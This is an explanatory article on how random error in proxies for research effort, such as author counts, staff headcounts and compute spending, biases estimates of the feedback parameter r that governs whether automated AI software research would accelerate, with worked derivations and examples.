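# Attenuation bias from noisy measures of research effort in estimates of the returns to AI software research

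## Research effort, software progress and the feedback parameter

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from more computing hardware and partly from better software, meaning the algorithms, training methods, data and code that let developers get the same result with less computing. Until recently people did nearly all the research behind that software, but AI systems are now doing a growing share. If they did all of it, each software improvement would increase the research effort available for the next one. Whether progress would then speed up or peter out depends on how strongly software progress responds to research effort, which economists summarise in one number, r.

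Analysts estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. They cannot observe research effort directly, so they use proxies such as counts of researchers or papers. Random error in a proxy makes effort look less influential than it is, which statisticians call attenuation bias. Explaining how this bias affects estimates of r requires a model of research and some regression terms.

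### The Jones law of motion

The standard model goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods, apply it to software among other fields. The law is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is software efficiency, the factor by which the computing needed for a given result has fallen since a starting date. If a task took 1,000 units of computing then and takes 250 now, A is 4. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, used as the rate of software progress. It is a continuous rate, so software that triples in efficiency every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. I is true research effort, the quantity of research input that drives progress. The constant θ only converts units.

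The exponent λ, the input elasticity, is the percentage rise in the rate of progress from 1% more effort at a given moment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input, "holding other inputs fixed". So λ compares two situations with the same A and different I. It falls below 1 when extra researchers duplicate each other's work or cannot split a problem among themselves. The exponent β, the difficulty parameter, is the percentage fall in the rate of progress when A is 1% higher and effort is fixed. It is positive when researchers find the easy ideas first.

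In an invented example, a field has 100 researchers, A = 1, λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 and a rate of progress of 0.5 a year. Doubling the field to 200 researchers multiplies the rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74, which raises it to 0.87. If the field instead stays at 100 researchers until A reaches 4, A^(−β) falls to one half and progress slows to 0.25 a year. Returning to 0.5 then requires doubling I^0.8, which takes about 238 researchers.

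### The feedback parameter

The feedback parameter, which much of the literature calls the "returns to research effort", is r = λ/β. It is the number of doublings of software efficiency that a field gets for each doubling of effort while its rate of progress holds steady. In the example, r is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The head count gives the same figure, because efficiency doubled twice, from 1 to 4, while effort had to rise from 100 to 238, or 1.25 doublings, to keep the pace constant, and 2/1.25 = 1.6.

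Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines the feedback parameter slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The two definitions agree when effort has grown exponentially for some time, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

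Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computing hardware stays constant. If A measures how cheaply those systems run, a doubling of A lets the same hardware run twice as many of them. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, I = cA for some constant c, which is the set-up in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion article to the survey by Erdil and colleagues. Substituting into the Jones law gives

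(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (cA)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Whether progress accelerates depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the rate of progress rises as A rises. If r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, so software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

Forethought makes the same point with a toy model in which progress consists of papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, even though the workforce doubles each time. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. Under the Jones law with λ = 1, r is 0.63 in the first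 case and 1.71 in the second (own calculation).

The speed-up implied by a given r depends on the individual values of λ and β. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of earlier estimates for three subfields of AI research. Each doubling of A then multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. This assumes that r stays constant, which it cannot do forever because software will eventually approach physical limits.

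The threshold also depends on the assumption that only research labour matters, and in particular that experiments do not hold research back. Software researchers use compute to test ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and a tenth to final training runs. Epoch AI accepts that its model overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments matter and software gains elsewhere do not greatly reduce the compute they need.

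Suppose research effort I combines labour L and experimental compute E as I = L^s E^(1−s), with s between 0 and 1. Under full automation, L grows in proportion to A while E stays fixed, so effort grows only as A^s, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1/s (own calculation). If s is one half, r must exceed 2. If every extra unit of labour needed a matching unit of compute, progress would not accelerate at any value of r.

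There is little evidence on which case applies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far labour can replace research compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need and that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, but it still lowers its best guess for r from roughly 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2 for the case where hardware stops growing.

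There is also a mismatch in A. The number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run depends on how much compute each one needs to run, but Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research measure training efficiency. We don't know how similar r is under the two measures. A value of 1 is therefore best read as the threshold of the simplest model, and even a perfect estimate of 1.1 or 0.9 would settle little.

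### The growth-rate ratio

The quickest way to estimate r needs only two numbers. Write g_A for the growth rate of software efficiency and g_I for that of research effort, and suppose that both series grow exponentially. Then g_A is constant, so the right-hand side of the Jones law must be constant too. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

0 = λ g_I − β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

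The growth-rate ratio estimates r by dividing the growth rate of productivity, or of software efficiency, by the growth rate of research effort. For the United States economy between 1948 and 2014, Erdil and colleagues divide productivity growth of 1.41% a year by research growth of 5.15% and get about 0.27. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, with research effort measured as a spending-weighted average of its inputs. This gives a ratio of ln 3/ln 3 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. However, the growth rate of software efficiency is far from settled. They also list an estimate that efficiency across all stages of AI development rises tenfold a year, which would put r at 2.1 with the same denominator (own calculation).

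The method goes wrong when growth is not steady. Keeping the term that vanished above, and writing x for the proportional change per year in the rate of progress itself, the law gives

g_A/g_I = r − x/(β g_I)

If effort is growing and progress is slowing down, x is negative and the ratio overstates r; if progress is speeding up, the ratio understates it. The gap can be large. For the chess program Stockfish, software efficiency grew by 55% a year and measured research input by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the Jones law with random shocks to the full series, they got λ = 0.392, β = 0.476 and an r of about 0.83. With those values, the law implies that the rate of progress was falling by roughly 15% a year (own calculation), far from a steady state.

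### The log-linear regression

To estimate λ and β separately, analysts use the ups and downs of the series as well as their trends. Write g for the rate of progress in a given period. Taking logarithms of the Jones law turns its powers into a sum:

ln g = constant − β ln A + λ ln I + u

The constant is ln θ. The last term, u, is the disturbance, which covers everything else that moved progress in that period, such as a lucky discovery. In practice, analysts measure g from one reading of A to the next and use average effort over the interval. Erdil and colleagues warn that A has to rise in every interval, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm.

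A regression finds the values of the constant, β and λ that fit the data best. It is easiest to see with one explanatory variable. Leave A out for the moment and take three periods in which log effort is 0, 1 and 2 while the log rate of progress is 0, 0.5 and 1.6 (invented figures). The variance of log effort measures how widely it spreads: it is the average squared distance from the mean, here (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The covariance of the two series is the average product of their distances from their own means, here 0.53. It is positive because the two rise together. The slope of the best-fitting line is

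slope = covariance ÷ variance of the explanatory variable

or 0.53/0.67 = 0.8. One unit more of log effort goes with 0.8 more in the log rate of progress, and since both variables are logarithms, the slope is an elasticity.

The fitted line passes through −0.1, 0.7 and 1.5. The residuals, which are the observed values minus the fitted values, are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. "Best-fitting" means that no other straight line has a smaller sum of squared residuals. The analyst uses the residuals to estimate the disturbances, which remain unobserved.

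With A back in the equation, the slope on ln I describes the effect of effort with A held fixed. A was not fixed in the historical data, so the regression adjusts for it statistically, which is equivalent to two steps. The first step fits a line that predicts log effort from log efficiency and keeps the residuals, which measure how far effort was above or below its usual level at that efficiency. The second step regresses the rate of progress on those residuals alone, and its slope equals the full regression's estimate of λ. All the information about λ therefore comes from the part of log effort that is uncorrelated with log efficiency.

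The variation in effort that doesn't move with efficiency can be very small. Both have tended to rise over time, and Erdil and colleagues find a correlation of 0.974 between them in the United States data. Squaring the correlation shows that about 95% of the variance in effort moves with efficiency, which leaves 5% for estimating λ. They estimate that the 67 yearly observations are equivalent to about three for distinguishing λ from β. If both series grew exactly exponentially, no separate variation would remain, and the regression could recover only the ratio λ/β, which is the growth-rate ratio.

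### The variable nobody observes

So far the derivations have treated I as known. An analyst who wants to run the regression has no such column of data and enters a proxy X in its place, a measured stand-in such as headcount, published papers, test counts or compute. Write the relation between the two as

ln X = ln I + v

where v is the error in the proxy. The regression that the analyst can actually run has ln X on the right-hand side, and its slope describes how progress varies with the measurement, error included. In general that slope is not λ, and when v is purely random the slope lies closer to zero.

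## What stands in for true research effort

Analysts build their proxies for research effort from records kept for other purposes: papers and the names on them, staff numbers at AI companies, spending on computing, or a weighted mixture of staff and computing. The choice of proxy can determine whether the estimate of r for a given technology is above or below 1.

Analysts first have to decide whose research counts. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where the input could be the few people who work on leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. Sometimes the boundary is so unclear that researchers give up. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light in their work on research productivity, but they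 did not know how to build a series that covered all the relevant research, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

### Papers and authors

Erdil and colleagues counted unique authors in four fields: computer vision; reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards; SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once; and linear programming, a standard optimisation method. They took the counts from OpenAlex, an open database that labels academic papers by subject. They required both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels for computer vision, and one label for each of the other fields.

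An author count misses people who do not publish, including many staff at companies that keep their methods secret. It also gives a professor who spends two weeks a year on a subject the same weight as a doctoral student who works on nothing else. When a paper is misclassified, the count wrongly includes or omits its authors, and a researcher whose name is spelled two ways may be counted twice. In a field with thousands of authors, these classification and name errors partly cancel out.

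The double label in computer vision is a bigger worry. A researcher who had worked on vision for years and took up deep learning in 2014 is counted as new effort that year. The count therefore probably grew faster than actual effort.

Erdil and colleagues had a single average growth figure for software efficiency in each field. The table gives their results and the doubling time for the number of authors, calculated here from their growth-rate ratios.

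| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Growth-rate ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

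One growth figure cannot determine λ, β and θ separately. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts from a spread of plausible parameter values (the prior) and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. A single observation narrowed that interval considerably, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1.

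The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are very close to the growth-rate ratios, partly because of the prior. Erdil and colleagues set the initial speed of progress in the prior to r times the growth rate of effort, which is the steady state where the growth-rate ratio equals r exactly. They warn that this choice significantly affects the results.

The output figures are also rough. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues started from an abstract reporting that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They combined this with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware to get a two-year doubling time for software. The intervals cover uncertainty about the parameters and about luck in research, but not the possibility that the number of authors is a poor measure of effort.

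In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 14 November 2025 newsletter in Epoch AI's collection *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise, counting papers instead of authors. Counting papers gives more weight to people who produce more. But papers are also an output of research, so if researchers start to split the same work into more papers, effort appears to rise.

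*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The computer vision estimate is about 12% below the one from author counts, and both ends of its range are lower by a similar proportion. If the two estimates differ only in whether they measure research effort by papers or authors, papers must have grown about 14% faster than authors (own calculation).

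For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers with the labels "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They point out that this leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of the network and owe much to work in computer vision. But adding every vision paper would include many that have nothing to do with language.

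### Laboratory headcount

Staff numbers at AI companies include people who never publish, and they relate more directly to the most advanced models. Ho and Whitfill put the growth of OpenAI's staff since November 2022 at 0.85 log points a year, which multiplies staff by about 2.3 each year (e^0.85). Tadepalli cites growth of about 140% a year across AI laboratories, or 0.88 log points. These two figures are close, but one comes from an Epoch AI newsletter and the other from Epoch AI data, so they are hardly independent. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

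Total staff includes salespeople, lawyers and product teams. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts for their four companies from PitchBook, a commercial database that has roughly one figure a year and does not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. They note that this is not a problem if the ratio between the two groups stays constant, but it may well change in a company that is turning research into products. Suppose a laboratory grows from 500 to 2,000 people in two years while the research share falls from 80% to 50% (invented figures). Headcount then grows by 0.69 log points a year, while the number of researchers rises from 400 to 1,000, or only 0.46 log points a year.

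Annual headcounts also introduce timing error, because an analyst who needs effort at other dates has to interpolate between them. The interpolated line is smooth even if the company hired half its new staff in a single month.

Headcount also misses research that AI systems do themselves. Whitfill and Wu assume that this was zero before 2025, though they call 2024 a borderline case. The assumption would not hold for later years. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, but a headcount series that runs into 2026 leaves out a growing amount of effort.

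Tadepalli uses headcount to estimate "efficiency returns", meaning r when software efficiency is defined by the compute needed to run AI systems at a fixed level of performance. The numerator is efficiency growth of 0.92 log points a year, a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 from falling prices for running open models. Three estimates of training efficiency growth get a sixth each: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for a narrow measure that counts only gains available at any scale.

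The denominator is headcount growth of 0.86, with a range of 0.64 to 1.15. The resulting ratio is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli acknowledges that the numerator and denominator cover different periods. The headcounts start in late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the other efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012.

Tadepalli then compares how much each parameter matters, using simulations that draw each one from its range. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the variance in whether software progress runs away, compared with 11% for the true growth rate of research inputs. Although this split depends heavily on the ranges used, it seems to make mismeasured effort a secondary problem.

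Efficiency growth ranges from 0.42 to 2.02, almost a factor of five, while input growth varies by less than a factor of two. The upper end of the input range comes from counting experimental compute as well as staff. The lower end mirrors the upper end on a logarithmic scale and is not based on any measurement. One alternative in the appendix, the growth of research and engineering staff across the whole sector, is about 23% a year (0.21 log points), far below the range. Input growth contributes about 15% of the variance in the logarithm of efficiency returns with Tadepalli's range, and would contribute about 60% if the range started at 0.21 (own calculations).

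### Compute and spending

A count of staff leaves out experimental compute, which has grown even faster than staff and which outsiders can rarely observe. Whitfill and Wu estimated each company's training compute by adding up Epoch AI's figures for the models it released in a year. In years when a company released no major model, they carried the previous year's figure forward. The series therefore has flat stretches followed by jumps, even when researchers worked at a steady pace.

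Whitfill and Wu then set research compute at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this their coarsest variable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 90% share for experiments at OpenAI in the same year, which implies nine times as much research compute as training compute, a ratio 27 times as high. Presumably much of the gap comes from different ways of separating research from training, but outsiders cannot check. Using the wrong fixed ratio makes the growth rate of research compute wrong only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

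Spending data are also hard to convert into effort. Erdil and colleagues note that doubling a large research budget may not double the effective input, because the extra demand raises prices. Economists often divide spending by researchers' wages to correct for this, but the last researchers a field attracts may be less productive than average.

The wages are uncertain too. Whitfill and Wu calculated average wages for DeepMind and the early years of OpenAI by dividing total staff spending in the financial statements by headcount, so an error in headcount can enter their analysis twice, once in the number of workers and once in the average wage. They estimated wages in most other cases from job postings, salary websites and news reports.

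The companies themselves have better data. Chan and colleagues propose that policymakers consider mandatory reporting. They write that to estimate r, analysts need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Some companies already publish indicators of research automation voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

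### Mixtures of staff and compute

For labour L and experimental compute E, with a labour share of spending s, the spending-weighted average that Cunningham and colleagues use for the growth of research effort is

g_I = s g_L + (1 − s) g_E

A third input is the compute that runs AI systems for research. Weighting inputs by their shares of spending is valid if markets are competitive, because an input's share then equals the percentage by which effort rises when that input rises by 1%.

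Ho and Whitfill applied the two-input version to OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and compute spending by about 1.3. They set the compute share at 0.67, halfway between two estimates. The first, 0.59, came from OpenAI's 2024 budget of 700 million dollars for salaries and a billion for research compute. The second, about 0.75, counted only research staff and added equity pay and other research costs. Effort therefore grew by 0.33 × 0.85 + 0.67 × 1.3 = 1.15 log points a year. They put growth in the training efficiency of language models at 1.1, so the growth-rate ratio is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

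The compute share has little effect on r, which is 0.99 with a share of 0.59 and 0.93 with a share of 0.75 (own calculation). The choice of effort proxy matters much more, as the next table shows by dividing the same efficiency growth of 1.1 by four measures of effort. The combinations are the report's own, except for the mixture.

| Measure of effort | Growth (log points a year) | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
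| OpenAI's compute spending | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 5.3 |

Ho and Whitfill's estimate from papers, 1.89, falls between the last two rows. They suspect that measures confined to AI companies make estimates of r too low, because companies also draw on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. But they also mention the counterargument that outside ideas may be much less useful to companies if nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models. If so, the sector-wide row includes a lot of research that contributed little.

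Counting compute as effort also raises the threshold for r from 1 to 1/s when only labour grows, where s is the labour share. If s is one third, the threshold is 3, far above an r of 0.96.

### Random noise, wrong trend and wrong scale

A proxy can go wrong in three ways, which have different effects on r. One equation covers them all:

ln X = c + k ln I + d t + e

Here t is time in years, and the constant c only reflects units. If research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute but is really half in every year, the error changes c but not growth rates or slopes. A perfect proxy has k = 1, d = 0 and e = 0.

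The term e is random noise, which varies from one observation to the next for reasons unrelated to research. Mislabelled papers cause it, as do headcounts taken in March one year and November the next. Patent counts, a common proxy in other industries, respond to changes in patent law even when research has not changed. Erdil and colleagues note that such data would lead an analyst to estimate very low values of λ. Statisticians call e classical measurement error when it is unrelated to true effort, software efficiency and the disturbance in the equation.

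When d is not zero, a proxy has the wrong trend and drifts steadily away from true effort. This happens when a company's research share falls as it hires salespeople, or when a database covers more journals each year. Unlike noise, this drift does not average out with more years of data.

Wrong scale means that k differs from 1, so a 1% rise in true effort raises the proxy by more or less than 1%. Spending probably has a k above 1, because part of each increase goes into higher wages. An author count also has a k above 1 if a field grows mainly by attracting people who work on it part-time. When true effort grows at a constant rate, a wrong scale and a wrong trend look the same in growth data alone, because both make the proxy grow at a constant rate that differs from the true one.

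### Which estimates are exposed to noise

Over a period of T years, the average growth rate of the proxy is

g_X = k g_I + d + (e_T − e_0)/T

where e_0 and e_T are the noise in the first and last year. The growth-rate ratio has g_X in its denominator, so a wrong trend or scale affects it in full. Noise enters only through the two end points, and its influence shrinks as the period gets longer. Suppose that each count is typically off by 10%. Over ten years the typical error in the growth rate is 0.1 × √2/10, or 0.014 log points, about 2% of the growth in computer vision authors. Over three years it is 0.047, or about 6% of the growth in OpenAI's staff (own calculations). These errors are small and, unlike attenuation, can go either way.

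Most published estimates of r for AI are ratios of growth rates, including Tadepalli's and Ho and Whitfill's, which uses staff and compute. Forethought's initial range of 1 to 4, from the report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also comes from comparing how fast software efficiency doubled in several domains with the growth of research inputs. Tadepalli also lists a related estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, which uses computer vision data and is centred on 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For all of these estimates, a proxy with the wrong trend is a much bigger problem than a noisy one.

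The Bayesian estimates that use papers and authors as proxies for effort draw on the whole effort series but compare it with a single growth figure for efficiency. In the Jones law, progress over a period depends on the sum of I^λ over its years, so errors in single years largely cancel. Attenuation becomes a serious concern when an analyst estimates λ from fluctuations in effort, as in the log-linear regression or the fits to US productivity and to Stockfish.

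The usual way to correct for attenuation is to estimate the proxy's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects true variation, and use it to adjust the slope. No estimate of r for AI research seems to include this correction, and a search of papers posted since June 2025 found none that did. The closest match was a study of wages, *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), in which two AI models score the same hidden characteristic of each occupation. The study estimates a reliability of 0.88 from the disagreement between the two sets of scores. It then uses each model's scores as an instrument for the other's, which raises the characteristic's estimated effect on wages from 0.080 to 0.100.

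The author presents the increase as what the reliability predicts, but dividing 0.080 by 0.88 gives 0.091, an increase of 14%, while the actual increase was 25%. The reliability may also be overestimated, because mistakes that both models make do not show up as disagreement. Counts of papers and authors from the same database would have this problem too, since a mislabelled paper distorts both.

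## Why random error shrinks the estimated input elasticity

Random error in a proxy for research effort shrinks the estimated input elasticity λ, and the shrinkage grows with the share of the proxy's variation that is noise. The shrinkage is often small when effort is the only explanatory variable. When the regression also includes software efficiency, which tends to rise with effort, the same noise can remove most of the estimate.

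### The classical assumptions

Suppose that a proxy has the right trend and the right scale, so that only a random error v separates measured from true effort:

ln X = ln I + v

For the log-linear regression, the classical assumptions that Hausman (2001) sets out in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* come to four conditions on v:

- It averages zero. This is only a convenience, since a constant error does not affect the slope.
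- It is uncorrelated with true log effort, ln I. A database that overlooks a larger share of researchers when a field is large would break this condition.
- It is uncorrelated with log efficiency, ln A. The condition fails if the database's coverage improves over the same years as the software.
- It is uncorrelated with the disturbance u. Suppose a lucky discovery speeds up progress and, in the same year, prompts researchers elsewhere to put the field's label on their papers. Then v and u rise together.

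The regression also needs what it would need with perfect data, namely that u is unrelated to true effort and to efficiency.

### One explanatory variable

Leave A out for the moment, so that the log rate of progress is ln g = constant + λ ln I + u. The analyst regresses ln g on ln X and gets

slope = Cov(ln g, ln X) ÷ Var(ln X)

where Cov and Var stand for covariance and variance. Substituting for ln g and ln X in the numerator gives four terms:

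Cov(λ ln I + u, ln I + v) = λ Var(ln I) + λ Cov(ln I, v) + Cov(u, ln I) + Cov(u, v)

The last three are zero under the assumptions, which leaves λ Var(ln I). In the denominator, Var(ln X) equals Var(ln I) + Var(v), because true effort and the error do not move together. Therefore

slope = λ × Var(ln I) ÷ [Var(ln I) + Var(v)] = λR

R is the proxy's reliability, the share of its variance that is true variation in effort. The error cancels out of the slope's numerator but stays in the denominator, so the slope is always closer to zero than λ.

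Four invented years show this in numbers. The true λ is 0.8, and there is no disturbance.

| Year | True log effort | Error | Measured log effort | Log rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2 | +1 | 3 | 1.6 |

True effort has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with progress, so regressing progress on true effort gives a slope of 0.8. Measured effort has the same covariance with progress but a variance of 2, so its slope is 0.4. The estimate is half the true value because the reliability, the ratio of true to measured variance, is 1/2.

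Year 4 has the highest reading, 3, but its true effort was only 2, and progress was no faster than in year 3. The most extreme readings tend to come from years when the error made high effort look higher or low effort look lower. Progress in those years is less extreme than it would be if the readings were accurate, which flattens the fitted line.

The slope shrinks more as the standard deviation of the error grows relative to that of true effort. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), the slope falls by 10% when the error's standard deviation is a third of true effort's, and by half when the two are equal.

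The factor R applies when the proxy keeps its own units, as the logarithm of a headcount does. Some analysts instead use an index rescaled to a variance of 1. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) shows that the slope is then multiplied by the square root of R, which is a smaller reduction, because rescaling also removes the extra spread that noise adds to the index. At a reliability of 0.64, the estimated slope is 80% of the true slope with a rescaled index and 64% with a raw measure.

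### More data and noisier outcomes

A larger sample does not reduce this bias if the new observations are as noisy as the old ones. As the sample grows, both variances converge to their long-run values and the slope converges to λR, which does not depend on the number of observations. Udny Yule (1927) made the same point about correlations in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, writing that errors of observation lower them and that "no mere increase in the number of observations" reduces the shortfall.

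A large sample can make the result more misleading. Suppose the true elasticity λ is 0.8 and R is 0.9, so the estimates centre on 0.72. With a standard error of 0.2, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 1.11, which includes the true value. A hundred times as many observations would reduce the standard error to 0.02 and narrow the interval to 0.68 to 0.76, which no longer includes 0.8 (own calculation).

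Random error in the rate of progress is much less harmful. If the analyst observes ln g + w, where w is noise unrelated to everything else, the equation becomes

ln g + w = constant + λ ln I + (u + w)

When only the outcome is noisy, its noise w adds to the disturbance u, so the estimate of λ is less precise but still right on average. If w has the same variance as u, the standard error rises by about 41% (own calculation). Hausman notes that noise in both the outcome and the proxy shrinks the slope by exactly as much as noise in the proxy alone.

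In the Jones regression, however, the analyst calculates the rate of progress from readings of A, which is also an explanatory variable. If the reading at the start of an interval is too high, it raises measured efficiency and lowers measured growth over the interval, so the error is not classical.

### From Adcock to the "Iron Law"

Hausman dates the problem of noisy variables to an 1878 paper by R. J. Adcock, who wanted to fit a line to points when both coordinates contain error. Finney (1996), in *A note on the history of regression*, explains that Adcock chose the line with the smallest sum of squared perpendicular distances to the points. Adcock made an algebra mistake, which Kummell corrected in 1879. The method fitted a line to such data but did not show how far off the estimates from an ordinary regression would be.

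The idea of reliability came from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman divided an observed test score into a true score and an error, used parallel tests to measure reliability, and worked out how to correct a correlation for the error. Revelle (2014) recounts in *Charles Spearman* that Spearman applied this correction to the low correlations researchers had found between simple mental tests and school performance, and concluded that they reflected poor measurement more than a weak underlying relationship.

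Economists were slow to follow. Griliches (1974), in *Errors in Variables and Other Unobservables*, recalls that Ragnar Frisch understood most of the difficulties but later left the field, and that for decades applied economists did little more than acknowledge them. The remedies were laborious, and economists mostly worked with totals for whole industries or countries, in which they expected random errors to cancel out. They took the problem seriously again only when they returned to data on individuals. Series of research effort are also totals, so it is still tempting to assume that their random errors cancel out.

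Hausman called this result the "Iron Law of Econometrics", meaning that estimates usually turn out smaller than expected. His example is a survey of studies on how schooling affects earnings, in which the downward bias was often between 25% and 33%.

Even so, Hausman makes an exception for many time series. If one noisy variable explains nearly all the variation in another, its reliability must be high, because the noise explains none of that variation. Long series of research effort tend to have high reliability. Suppose true effort grew by a steady 5.15% a year from 1948 to 2014, the average rate for the United States. The standard deviation of log effort over those years would be 0.97. If each year's figure were typically off by 10%, the reliability would be 0.99, and a λ of 1 would be estimated as 0.99 (own calculation). But this result holds only when effort is the sole explanatory variable.

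### Adding software efficiency

The regression must also include ln A, which is on the right-hand side of the Jones law. Efficiency rises with effort and makes further progress harder, so a regression without ln A would mix the effect of effort with that of efficiency. With perfect data, its slope on ln I would be λ − βb, where b is the slope from regressing ln A on ln I. In steady exponential growth, b equals λ/β, so the slope on ln I would be zero whatever the true value of λ (own calculation).

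With ln A included, the estimate of λ comes only from the part of measured effort that does not move with efficiency. Write I* for the part of true log effort that is uncorrelated with ln A. The error v is unrelated to ln A, so adjusting for efficiency removes none of it, and what remains of the proxy is I* + v. Repeating the earlier derivation with this remainder gives

slope = λ × Var(I*) ÷ [Var(I*) + Var(v)] = κλ

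Here κ is the conditional reliability, the share of the proxy's remaining variation that reflects variation in true effort after controlling for the other explanatory variables. Jerzak and Jessee give the same formula and note that κ never exceeds R. κ equals R only if true effort is uncorrelated with the other variables.

An analyst cannot observe I*, but can calculate κ from R and the correlation ρ between ln A and ln X. Set the variance of ln X to 100 units, and suppose that R is 0.98 and ρ² is 0.95. Then 98 units are true variation and 2 are noise. Efficiency accounts for 95 units, all of them true variation because the noise is unrelated to efficiency. Of the 5 units left, 3 are true and 2 are noise, so κ is 3/5 and the regression finds only 60% of λ. In general,

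κ = (R − ρ²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

After the adjustment for efficiency, noise that made up 2% of the original variance makes up 40% of what remains. Two series with strong trends are so sensitive to small errors because most of the true variation in effort is in the trend, and the adjustment removes the trend but keeps all the noise. A longer series may not help. If the extra years only extend the common trend, R and ρ both rise, but Var(I*) and Var(v), and therefore κ, stay the same.

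The formula also limits how unreliable the proxy can be. Under the classical assumptions, R must be at least ρ², because any variation the proxy shares with efficiency has to be true variation.

Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, used an equivalent formula to warn against adding too many controls. In his example, a year of schooling truly raises log wages by 0.1, and a tenth of the observed variance in schooling is error. A regression on schooling alone gives 0.115, which is too high because more able people tend to stay in school longer. Adding a perfect measure of ability that has a 0.5 correlation with schooling lowers the estimate to 0.087. If family background is also added, and the controls together explain half the variance in schooling, the estimate falls to 0.080. If the controls explained 90% of the variance, the estimate would be zero because the remaining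 variance would all be error.

Estimates for AI face the same trade-off. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r come from years in which compute and software progress grew together. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have come from compute, which would make the estimates of r too high. Adding compute to the regression as a control would remove this bias but could make attenuation much worse. Suppose the control raised the share of measured effort's variance that the other variables explain from 95% to 97%. At a reliability of 0.98, κ would fall from 0.60 to 0.33 (own calculation).

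### The United States productivity data

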